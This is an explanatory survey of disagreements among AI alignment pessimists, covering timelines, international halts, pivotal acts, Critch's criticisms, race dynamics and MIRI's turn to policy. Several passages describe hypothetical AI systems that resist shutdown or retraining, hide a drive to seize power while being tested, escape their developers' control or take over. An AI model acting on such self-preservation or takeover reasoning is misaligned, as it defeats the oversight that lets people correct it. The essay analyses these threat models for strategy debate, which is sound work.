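# How people who think AI alignment is very hard disagree about what to do

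## What do alignment pessimists agree on, and where do they part?

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers, or humanity as a whole, intend. Superintelligence is AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built it yet, but the leading AI companies are trying to. Alignment pessimists, as some of them call themselves, are a loose set of researchers, forecasters and campaigners who expect the attempt to end in catastrophe. They think aligning a superintelligence is very hard and that nobody will manage it in time on the present course.

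People who think alignment is very hard still disagree about what to do. Some campaign for an international ban, while others have taken jobs at the companies they worry about. This is partly because some are more pessimistic than others. But two people who expect the same outcome can reasonably back opposite plans, because a plan's merit also depends on whether governments or companies will adopt it and how much one more supporter would help.

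### Why they expect failure

The starkest version of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and Nate Soares leads. MIRI's *The Problem* traces much of the danger to how engineers make modern AI. They train a language model rather than write its behaviour line by line. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that engineers arrange billions of numbers in a repetitive structure, and that a fairly simple algorithm then adjusts the numbers over months. These numbers, called weights, determine what the model does, but no one can work out its behaviour by reading them. Training scores outputs, so a model whose weights encoded the developers' aims would get the same score as one that gave identical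 answers throughout training because they happened to serve a different aim.

MIRI uses the word "aims" to describe an AI's behavior, not feelings. Its example is Stockfish, the top chess program, which changes its moves whenever an opponent blocks them but keeps playing to win. MIRI argues that any system able to finish long projects full of obstacles will be just as persistent, because such projects require it. People can be obstacles too, since a system is less likely to reach almost any goal if someone switches it off or retrains it. A capable system would therefore have reason to resist both, even without anything like a survival instinct.

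The standard analogy for which goals training would produce is evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who passed on their genes, and it produced a taste for sugar and fat that tracked good nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to instil similar substitute goals, which match the intended goal in familiar conditions but not in new ones. Researchers call the problem of getting a chosen goal into a system inner alignment, as distinct from outer alignment, the problem of choosing the right goal. Kraus objects that evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, devise clever tests and change course. That objection is fair, and its strength depends mostly on how good the tests are.

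Developers can safely test a system only while it is too weak to take over, but they need it to behave well once it is strong enough. Yudkowsky and Soares call these two conditions Before and After. The online supplement to their book illustrates the difference with a co-worker, Bob, who is in the running for national dictator. Commenters reproduced the passage under *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Bob's colleagues first make him mock dictator of a town, and he behaves well. But the townspeople are watching and could still beat him up, and he has no army to send against parliament, so his good conduct is poor evidence about what he would do with real power. With a superintelligence there is also no second trial, because if the first system able to take over does so, nobody could correct the mistake.

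An alignment researcher in the same LessWrong discussion answered that there will be many Bobs. AI systems will do an intern's work, then a manager's, and later perhaps run something like a town and a province. The researcher expected a series of visible and increasingly large failures that developers could learn from, because imperfect systems would have to hide any disposition to seize power perfectly throughout. Kraus likewise finds no clear reason to expect a sudden jump from AIs that people can study safely to the first ones that could overpower them.

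Defenders of the argument replied that even if developers caught and fixed every early failure, they might never have tested the repaired safeguards on a system that could defeat humans. This reply holds even if progress is perfectly smooth, but it doesn't show how likely the safeguards are to fail at that point. One defender attributed the remaining dispute to "a brute difference in intuition".

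Pessimists differ in how likely they think disaster is. MIRI's leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments act soon and aggressively. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human ratings and recently joined OpenAI's board, is less certain but still alarmed. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview published by Patel, he spoke as a private citizen and thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead at full speed.

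Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out a solution to alignment as they speed up research. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI able to do this would already be too dangerous to trust. This disagreement probably matters more for choosing a plan than the gap between 50% and 90%, because whether more capable AI can be part of the solution depends on who is right.

### How much time they think is left

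MIRI is imprecise about dates. It would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if that took two decades. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, tries to be more exact. Its dates moved only gradually for much of 2026. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

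In November the timelines became much shorter. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had examined Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

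All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They roughly mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Previously, even Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, gave it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

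Much of the forecast is fairly crude extrapolation. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives a superhuman researcher in July or September 2027. Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work give a date of mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on which research tasks it has automated give late 2027. None of these methods includes the extra speed from further automation. The project's fuller model does, and its median is February 2027 when the forecasters keep only the runs that match the 1.7-fold figure. The date is later if they also require the runs to match a smaller acceleration in May.

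Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to think that people were reacting too strongly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, whereas people with longer timelines doubt the next step, from automated AI research to beating experts in fields where data is slow to collect. He also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the speed-up, and he distrusts staff reports of its size. If AI made each researcher seven times faster, he calculates, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about a similar trade, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times. Tadepalli's point about other fields doesn't undermine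 the 2027 date for automated AI research, but it considerably weakens the 35–65% figure.

Others who take the danger seriously give estimates in between. Christiano puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of AI that outdoes any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. They agreed that either probability was high enough to require a sensible plan.

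Timing affects which plan pessimists favor. Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows, as well as plans that fail if the crucial events come later. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Most of what pessimists propose would either delay superintelligence or depend on someone else having delayed it.

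### The plans

MIRI wants a halt, an enforced international stop to building more capable general AI, which is the most direct way to buy time. A pause is any temporary stop, whether by one company, one country or all of them. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China under which AI would advance slowly and openly and superintelligence would be delayed until about 2040. Plan A uses the name Plan S for a full shutdown of frontier AI development lasting decades.

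Some pessimists would use the extra time to enhance human intelligence, by genetic, neural or other means, so that smarter people can work on alignment. Others would build only narrow AI, which is very capable in one field, such as protein design, but lacks general planning ability. Some propose a pivotal act, a single decisive action by a small group, usually with the help of advanced AI, that stops anyone else from building dangerous systems. Others work inside AI companies. *A guide to the AI tribes* reports the argument that only a cautious company at the frontier can do the necessary research, push its rivals to adopt better practices and warn of the dangers with authority.

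Several of these proposals are compatible. Enhancement, for instance, is slow, so it makes little sense without a halt. Others conflict, because a group that plans to use advanced AI for a pivotal act must first build the kind of system a halt would forbid.

### Two camps or two plans

In October 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark sorted the AI safety community into two camps. He was a leading promoter of that month's Superintelligence Statement, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. People in Camp A want to race to superintelligence safely. They think someone will build it regardless, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and would rather their own company or country got there first. People in Camp B oppose the race because they expect it to end in uncontrollable AI, tyranny or extinction. The split divided people who had agreed publicly about the danger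 in 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic endorsed the same one-sentence warning about extinction as many of their critics.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply by a self-described alignment pessimist, argues that asking which side people are on is counterproductive, and sorts activities instead. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later, from a better position. Plan 2 is to make the transition go as well as possible even if the race continues. Anyone working on one plan has good reason to welcome work on the other as insurance.

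The writer adds that Plan 2 seems to receive far more money, so someone who has more hope for Plan 2 might still do more good by supporting Plan 1. The imbalance is plausible, but the post offers no figures for it. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had moved more than $530 million to AI risk by late 2025, according to *A guide to the AI tribes*, but that total is not split by plan. Its main donor was a major early investor in Anthropic.

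The writer thinks some people working on Plan 2 are sincere, while others mainly want status and have persuaded themselves that they must reach superintelligence first. The two groups share workplaces and friends, and the sincere ones grow reluctant to endorse a stop in public because they want to fit in. The writer worries that demanding everyone choose a side would push the sincere people closer to the status-seekers just when pessimists most need their signatures.

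Commenters found the claim of compatibility too generous in one respect, and they have a point. Someone who has given up on stopping the race and believes their own company is the most careful has a motive to speed up. Speeding up conflicts with a treaty campaign much more than safety research does. Plan 1 is also a very broad category, as its author admits. It includes both a decades-long shutdown and a supervised advance toward 2040, so it hides much of what pessimists disagree about.

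### A simple model of the choice

For an individual, the gain from backing a plan is the added chance that governments or companies adopt it, times the difference that adoption makes to humanity's survival:

G = Δp × (S₁ − S₀)

Here Δp is the added chance of adoption, S₁ is the chance of survival with the plan in force, and S₀ is the chance without it.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Ana and Ben are equally pessimistic, and both put the chance of survival at 5% by default and 70% under a long halt, a difference of 65 percentage points. Ana thinks a career in advocacy would raise the chance of a halt by 0.1 percentage points, which would raise the chance of survival by 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.065 points. Ben thinks it would raise the chance of a halt by 0.01 points, and so the chance of survival by 0.0065 points. Both think a safety job in an AI lab would directly raise the chance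 of survival by 0.02 points. By these estimates, Ana should campaign and Ben should take the job, and each does roughly three times better than by making the other's choice. The two careers would be equally good if advocacy raised the chance of a halt by about 0.03 points.

Nobody can measure these quantities, and two honest guesses can easily differ tenfold. Small changes elsewhere also flip the answer. If Ana came to think that a halt would raise survival only to 20%, because nobody would solve alignment in the meantime, campaigning would be worth 0.015 points and the lab job would be the better choice. Short timelines can also flip the answer. If she instead saw a 75% chance that superintelligence would arrive before her campaign had any effect, her original gain would fall to about 0.016.

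Side effects matter too, and disagreements about them lead pessimists to accuse each other of doing harm. Suppose Ben's presence in the lab makes the company look responsible and so lowers the chance of a halt by 0.04 points. That lowers the chance of survival by 0.026 points, more than the 0.02 his work adds. Ana would then think Ben is doing harm, while Ben, who doubts the side effect, would think he is doing the best he can.

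A participant in the discussion under *Plan 1 and Plan 2* listed reasons why informed people hesitate to back a stop, and most of them would change a value in the formula. AI may be easy to correct if developers cap its abilities, or a sudden explosion in capability may be unlikely, and either would make survival more likely by default. A long pause may become unstable or create a stifling bureaucracy, which would lower the value of a halt. Governments may refuse to act until they have seen frightening demonstrations, in which case advocacy now adds little. The formula leaves out one reason on the list, which is that an AI that replaced humanity might itself have moral value. A person who gives that possibility weight will not rank plans by human survival alone.

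## What is a pivotal act, and is it right to plan one?

The pivotal act is a plan for surviving superintelligence that was meant to work even if governments refuse to cooperate. Most other plans need their cooperation. A small group would build the first very capable AI and use it once to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one, which would give humanity time to solve alignment properly. The plan requires little from politicians but a lot of progress in alignment research. Everyone outside the group would also have to live with a decision they had no say in.

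### The definition

Yudkowsky introduced the term "pivotal act" and tried to keep it narrow. His strict definition is an act that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. By late 2021, researchers mostly used the term for a good event that either settles the outcome in humanity's favour or makes a good outcome drastically more likely.

He expected people to use the word too broadly, because almost any project helps a little through a long enough chain of consequences. A paper on robot lorries and unemployment might improve economic policy, which might calm international relations and slow an arms race, but that wouldn't make it pivotal. He compared the future of AI to turning over cards until an ace appears, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace a fatal one. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but one that raised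 it from 50% to 51% wouldn't be, though it would still be well worth having.

A pivotal act in this sense doesn't have to stop other AI projects. In one of his examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, giving each about 27 years to think for every day that passes outside. Most of the argument, though, has been about acts that forcibly stop every other AI project.

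Some people would drop the term "pivotal act". In *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter objects that the term draws an artificial line through the range of possible actions and encourages heroics, which are mostly not how people make complex systems safer. That warning is fair, but the strict definition forces people to ask whether a modest measure would stop the most reckless developer, and many modest measures wouldn't.

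### The dilemma in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument for a pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. His usual example is "burn all GPUs" (the graphics processors used to train AI), which he said he did not advocate. He used it as a stand-in because he thought every real candidate lay outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can discuss respectably. He chose a task slightly harder than necessary, to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

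The argument runs as follows.

1. Refusing to build AGI only buys time. Chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build it. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leader can destroy the world, five others can too. Restraint by the big developers delays this but doesn't prevent it, unless progress in both hardware and software stops across the whole Earth.
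2. A weak AI does not stop the others. A sponge is perfectly safe, he remarks, but making one won't keep a careless rival from destroying the world six months later.
3. Someone must therefore use an AI to do something that people can't already do. Rivals who don't want anyone to stop them are about as capable as the people who would like to, so the AI has to find plans that neither side could have found.
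4. People can't check such a plan by working out all its effects. If they could, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field.
5. An AI that can carry out the plan can also kill everyone, so it must already be aligned. Its makers can't get there by trial and error either, since they won't get a thousand failed attempts at something so conspicuous.

Yudkowsky concludes that no "pivotal weak act" exists, because an AI too weak to be dangerous can't stop other developers. An AI strong enough to stop them is safe only if its makers have already solved alignment, the problem they wanted time to work on.

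Yudkowsky is probably right about the technical side, though part of his evidence is that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and not found one. His argument is weaker on politics, because what people can do to each other's AI projects depends on what governments are willing to do, and that changes. A group of governments that controlled the supply of advanced chips could stop a lot of dangerous development without superhuman help. *AGI Ruin* makes an exception for a worldwide stop but treats one as unavailable. So the case for a pivotal act holds only if aligning a powerful AI is more feasible than reaching an international agreement, and Yudkowsky was deeply pessimistic about both. Some pessimists hope that narrow AI tools offer a way out of this dilemma.

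### Why one task looked easier than all of human values

The plan had some appeal because the AI would not need to share human values in full. *Task-directed AGI*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work that Yudkowsky helped to write, contrasts two designs, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms. A Sovereign pursues long-term goals on its own, so its makers must get those goals right. A Genie carries out orders of limited scope. It can ask its users what they meant, it needs only enough power for the job, and its job eventually ends. Explaining "cure cancer" to an AI, including which methods it must not use, is hard, but probably easier than explaining everything people value. The article suggests that this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

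Limiting an AI is also hard. Yudkowsky says in *Limited AGI* (2017) that more power and intelligence help with almost any task, so the AI's makers would have to suppress the tendency to acquire them throughout the system. By 2022 he thought building a limited AI was less hopeless than building one with full human values, but still hopeless enough to be lethal. He compared it to training a system on arithmetic until it has grasped the general rules, and then asking it to believe that 222 + 222 = 555. Training might produce that answer on familiar problems, but the exception would very likely break on new ones. Accepting shutdown is a similar exception, because being switched off generally stops an AI from finishing its task. MIRI had tried and failed to find a mathematical description of an agent that would accept shutdown without seeking it.

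Christiano, in comments under the Arbital article, doubted that the limited design was much safer. He compared an AI that asks people for each instruction with one that predicts what they would say. The AI that asks needs a person for every medium- or long-term decision, which soon becomes impractical. The AI that predicts will sometimes be wrong, but he expected most of its mistakes to be harmless, because it can predict that users won't order their own deaths without a subtle grasp of human values. Yudkowsky replied that a useful AI that killed people only when it made a factual mistake would be a full solution to alignment, and that Christiano had not shown how to build one. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a Sovereign was much harder to build than a limited AI.

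If Christiano is right about how much careful limits handicap an AI, a group using such an AI could act first only if it was far ahead of its rivals. People at MIRI tended to expect a large lead, because they expected a sudden jump in capability. Someone who expects gradual progress and close competition has much less reason to think a cautious group could act first.

### Critch's objection

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, criticized the plan in two posts in 2022. He agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the first safe project lets the others continue, one of them will probably build something fatal, though he would have said "the world" lets them continue, not "the group". But he denied that the first group should therefore use its AI to shut the others down by force. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it has AGI.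 It can show these to influential, neutral outsiders who had not believed they were possible, and who can then help bring in regulation. He thought supporters of a pivotal act had assumed that the technologists must do everything themselves.

His larger complaint was that the intention does harm years before anyone acts on it. A company planning to shut down its rivals must hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Other institutions will distrust its staff and refuse to work with them. As the company grows, the staff will start to distrust each other too, because new recruits will have doubts and old ones will leave. If the company gets a powerful system, it will feel pressed to use that system before competitors can respond. Those competitors will hear about the plan from former employees. They may fear for their property and even their physical safety,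 and so take more risks to get such a system first. Critch added that a chief executive would find it unnerving to employ people willing to carry out such a plan, since one of them might act against the company itself.

*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* puts the point about racing in a small game. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race. Racing leads to catastrophe with probability p, which both value at −1, and the status quo is worth 0. Otherwise one of them builds a friendly AI and immediately controls all further development. The winner gets u₁ and the loser u₂, which is lower. A developer that races alone can expect

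(1 − p)u₁ − p

This is better than the status quo whenever u₁ is greater than p/(1 − p). If the other side is already racing, joining is always better, because the danger stays the same and joining adds a chance of winning.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 30%, u₁ is 1 and u₂ is −0.5. A developer that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.4. If both race, each has an expected payoff of −0.125, which is worse than if neither raced, but a developer that holds back while the other races has an expected payoff of −0.65, so both race. Winning is worth this much only if the winner can stop the loser. Otherwise the loser might run the 30% risk again, which would raise the total chance of catastrophe to 51%. A real race would probably be worse than this game in one respect, because haste tends to increase p.

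Critch thought humanity should have some means of forcibly disabling hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI escapes its developers' control or a state builds one recklessly. But he objected to AI companies being the ones to plan it.

Critch's second post proposed what he called a pivotal process. Suppose the internet became much more secure and included a distributed system for shutting down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on the world, it would be a pivotal act. If many states and companies each agreed to build a part, the outcome could be the same, but the change would come piecemeal and nobody would have to fear a sudden attempt to take control. Critch accepted Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act is enough, and saw it as a reason not to rely on a single actor. He argued that a pivotal process was safer and more practical to attempt,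 but did not predict that it would succeed.

### The replies

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening than his own mainly because it was vaguer. He asked how secure the internet would be, who would monitor every computer, what would happen to countries that refused, and how anyone would keep the operators friendly to their citizens. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank about how scary these things are. One reader thought the dispute was about whether anyone could name a route to a pivotal outcome that stayed within the Overton window. It was not clear that Critch's example did.

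That is a good objection to the example, but it only partly answers Critch. An inspection system can still be coercive when many states have negotiated it, but those states can argue over its limits in advance and watch each other run it, which they couldn't do with a secret project.

Another commenter, who thought most of humanity's hope lay in a pivotal act, worried more about the stigma. The commenter argued that even someone who sees a 10% chance that such an act will prove necessary should want people to be able to discuss it and prepare. The commenter suggested looking for less destructive acts, such as running fast copies of the best thinkers to monitor AI development. The reply also distinguished two meanings of "safer", since a rule may make a project less likely to cause a disaster while making a disaster from some other source more likely. In the early weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic,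 American regulators prevented harm from faulty tests by blocking tests, but the lack of testing did more harm. Adding partners and procedures to the most careful AI project could similarly let a careless one overtake it.

An opponent in the same thread thought the disagreement was really about whether change comes gradually or in jumps. People who expect jumps see little use in shifting many institutions a little, and people who think doom is nearly certain are more willing to gamble. The defender rejected the comparison with gambling and thought of a pivotal act as a particular key to a particular lock. When asked for numbers, the defender gave about a 2–5% chance that, if humanity is saved, it will be through a pivotal process. The opponent gave roughly the same figure for a planned pivotal act.

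DeepMind's alignment team sided with Critch later in 2022, when its members gave their opinions on *AGI Ruin*. One member explained that the disagreement was mainly factual. Most of the team thought it unlikely that survival would require "a discrete action by a small group of people that flips the gameboard". They also objected on principle, partly for Critch's reasons. The factual disagreement matters more in practice, because someone who objects only on principle might still accept a pivotal act in a desperate enough emergency, while most of the team did not expect an emergency that would require one.

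### Force without consent

People generally accept that someone may break down a neighbour's door to put out a fire. Defenders of a pivotal act can say that the same principle applies when a danger would kill everyone and there is no time to ask permission. But the principle applies only if the danger is real and close, force is necessary, and the intervention isn't likely to do as much damage as it would prevent.

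The condition about damage is the hardest to meet. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. If the alternative is near-certain extinction, this gamble improves almost everybody's prospects, and most people would presumably consent if they believed the premise. But most people don't believe it, and even pessimists disagree about how likely extinction is without a pivotal act. If that risk is 20% and the act itself has a 30% chance of killing everyone, the group that carries it out makes extinction more likely.

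The group would also estimate both numbers itself, including the reliability of its own AI, in secret and in a hurry. And there might be several such groups. If ten groups each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that the time had come, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one would act on the mistake. If any sincere group may act on its own judgement, the most confident group effectively makes the decision.

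Wei Dai, a long-standing critic of MIRI's old strategy, makes a related case in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), arguing that the plan was bad even given what people knew around 2013. Dai first described the plan as building a friendly AI "to take over the world", but softened the wording after others objected. In the discussion, Dai said that a group should launch such a system only after thousands of first-rate researchers had examined it over years or decades, as cryptographers do with new standards. MIRI's plan did not allow for this because it needed speed and secrecy.

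A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* replied that some of these faults are unavoidable, because any such project will probably expose the whole world to a dire risk that most people don't want it to take, and if it waits for global consent, someone else will build the AI first. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the existing race is more respectable, since the companies racing to superintelligence haven't asked for the world's consent either. The lack of consent therefore doesn't by itself show that a pivotal act would be worse than letting the race continue, but it is a reason to prefer any plan that can obtain consent and still work.

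The moral problem remains even if a pivotal act succeeds. Arbital notes that users of an AI that follows orders face temptation for as long as they have it, whereas with a Sovereign the temptation comes mainly during development. One participant in the DeepMind discussion thought that if a pivotal act became necessary, it should leave the political system alone except where AI safety required a change. The participant expected this to be difficult because people with that much power would be extremely tempted to remake the world to suit their politics. Stopping every rival might not remove the time pressure either, since the people in control could still disagree about what to do next, and one faction might rush to build a superintelligence before another got its way.

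A pivotal act would be easiest to defend if outsiders could verify that catastrophe was imminent and that the AI was safe. But a group that could prove both would have a good chance of persuading governments to act, and so would have much less excuse for acting alone.

### What became of the idea

Since 2023, MIRI has instead put its main effort into campaigning for an international halt. The defences of a private pivotal act in the 2025 discussion of Dai's post are heavily qualified. One researcher who had worked towards a limited AI thought that nobody should build AGI, and called the limited design a bad plan because it is so difficult. But the researcher thought that if someone was going to build AGI anyway, and a safe design somehow survived comprehensive scrutiny, building that design first might be right. Dai would not endorse even this, because people tend to think that they are careful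 and others are reckless. A comment on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* adds that listing the plan's faults doesn't settle much, because its supporters already knew it was very bad but thought the alternatives were worse.

The reasoning behind pivotal acts has lasted better when applied to states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, describes a US National Project based on scenarios by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The American government would take increasingly direct control of domestic AI development, hold other countries back and race to build AI far smarter than human experts. It could then use the resulting military advantage to keep other countries from building dangerous AI. This is very close to a pivotal act by a government. An elected government has a better claim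 to use force than a company does, but it has no mandate from the rest of the world.

Barnett and Scher think the United States may well try this and that it would be too dangerous. They list seven ways it could fail:

- The American lead could disappear.
- Dangerous capabilities could spread to terrorists or rogue states.
- Rivals could respond with war or sabotage.
- Technical limits could stall progress.
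- The AI could be misaligned.
- Superintelligence might not yield a decisive advantage, for example because it couldn't overcome nuclear deterrence.
- Officials could seize power with the AI, or be too afraid of such abuses to use it at all.

Even if the project had an independent 80% chance of avoiding each of the seven failures, it would have only about a 21% chance of avoiding them all. *Against Racing to AGI* argues more generally that national races increase the risk of nuclear instability and make technical safety research less likely to work, and that the benefits of winning may be smaller than supporters think.

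Deterrence is the other strategy related to the pivotal act. In what Barnett and Scher call Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to interfere with any rival that gets too far ahead. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues described a similar arrangement in 2025 under the name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Deterrence needs no superhuman AI, so it partly avoids the dilemma in *AGI Ruin*, but the threat has to remain credible indefinitely. AI projects must be secure enough to keep out terrorists, but not so secure that rival governments can't see what is happening and interfere. That may be possible while frontier training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but probably not if it comes to need so few that a project could hide.

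Barnett and Scher rate the risks of each course as follows. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which private companies develop AI with little government intervention. Lock-in means that the world gets stuck with a harmful order, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
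| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Barnett and Scher already favoured a halt when they made these judgements, and their low ratings for a halt assume that countries manage to establish one, which they admit is difficult. The ratings are still informative about the National Project, which scores better than the present course only on misuse, and worse on both war and lock-in. Barnett and Scher think the project might have one benefit, because a government that had brought all its frontier development together would have fewer developers to stop if it changed its mind. They also ask whether countries that threatened each other with sabotage could come to prefer a verifiable agreement.

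## Why did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turn from research to a ban?

MIRI's leaders campaigned for a halt because they had lost hope in their own research by the end of 2021 and then found, in 2023, that politicians and the public would listen to them.

MIRI had changed direction before. Clara Collier recounts in Asterisk's *More Was Possible* that Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 to build a superintelligence, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. By about 2003 he had decided that this was wrong and turned to alignment. From 2013 MIRI concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner forms beliefs and makes decisions, and in 2017 it began a programme that involved more engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that the newer programme had largely failed. A year later Yudkowsky saw no way out "through hard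 work alone".

### Death with dignity, April 2022

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy called "death with dignity". A colleague explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the title was a joke but the pessimism was real. MIRI had not stopped trying to reduce the risk from AI, and some of its researchers were less pessimistic than Yudkowsky. When the colleague surveyed them a year earlier, the five who replied put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

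The post was largely about morale. If humanity's chance of survival is close to zero, doubling it leaves it close to zero, and people lose the will to work. Yudkowsky suggested counting progress in the log odds of survival instead. If p is the chance of survival, the score is

D = log₂(p / (1 − p))

and each doubling of the odds adds one point of "dignity". Going from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about one point, and so does going from 50% to 67%, even though the second step adds 167 times as much chance of survival. From any one starting point, though, D goes up whenever p does, so the score never changes which of two certain improvements is better. It just makes small improvements feel worth the trouble.

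Yudkowsky also warned against betting everything on an unlikely assumption just because the alternative is doom. People who do this rarely stop at one assumption, and three independent assumptions with a 10% chance each have only a one in a thousand chance of all being true. He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because people had kept facing the facts until something went unexpectedly well and they could use it.

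*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply on LessWrong, accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. But its author found the slogan "die with dignity" depressing and expected to work less well with it in mind. The reply suggested looking for "outs" instead, a term for cards that can still rescue a losing hand. The two attitudes probably lead to much the same work, though a person looking for outs may slip more easily into the wishful planning that Yudkowsky warned about.

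In the post, Yudkowsky saw almost no hope in politics. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He also expected that nobody would end up listening to the people who understood the danger, but within a year he had some reason to doubt that.

### The TIME article, March 2023

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Both were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected. An open letter then demanded a pause in AI development. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, published in TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, which governments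 would agree to enforce with military strikes if necessary.

The article was the magazine's most-read page for a week, and MIRI was surprised by how reasonably people outside the field responded. In May the heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence warning about extinction. Later that year Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking everyone present for their probability of doom. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended and saw senators taking notes. MIRI would not have predicted anything like this at the start of the year.

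This was good evidence that officials would listen, but much weaker evidence that they would act. Some of the interest also faded. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy recalls that people soon "moved on" and began using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties.

### Policy first, research last

MIRI changed its strategy during 2023 and explained the change in early 2024. It put policy first, supported by public communication, and research last. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them out of reckless hands. In its April newsletter, MIRI (2024) reported that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about agreements between governments.

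Bourgon thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but still more likely to than any other plan he knew of. In the simple model of choosing a plan, Δp, the added chance that governments adopt a halt, had risen from almost nothing to something small. That was enough to justify the turn to policy, because MIRI already believed that a halt would make an enormous difference and that research would probably fail without one. If governments wouldn't agree to stop, MIRI's fallback was for them to at least build an "off switch", the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later.

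MIRI's view of the technical problem changed much less. In 2014 Soares reportedly gave humanity a 5% chance of building good enough safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate of humanity's chances rose above 10% for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the cooperative spirit impressed him. It fell again when politics got worse and he lost confidence in some of the people he had met there. Even then, his hopes depended heavily on what people might do. Yudkowsky had once put the chance of survival nearer 50%, but he lost hope before 2022 and has been about equally pessimistic since.

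MIRI supports a ban, but it has said that never developing superintelligence would be an enormous tragedy. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to last long enough for people to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter humans can work on alignment.

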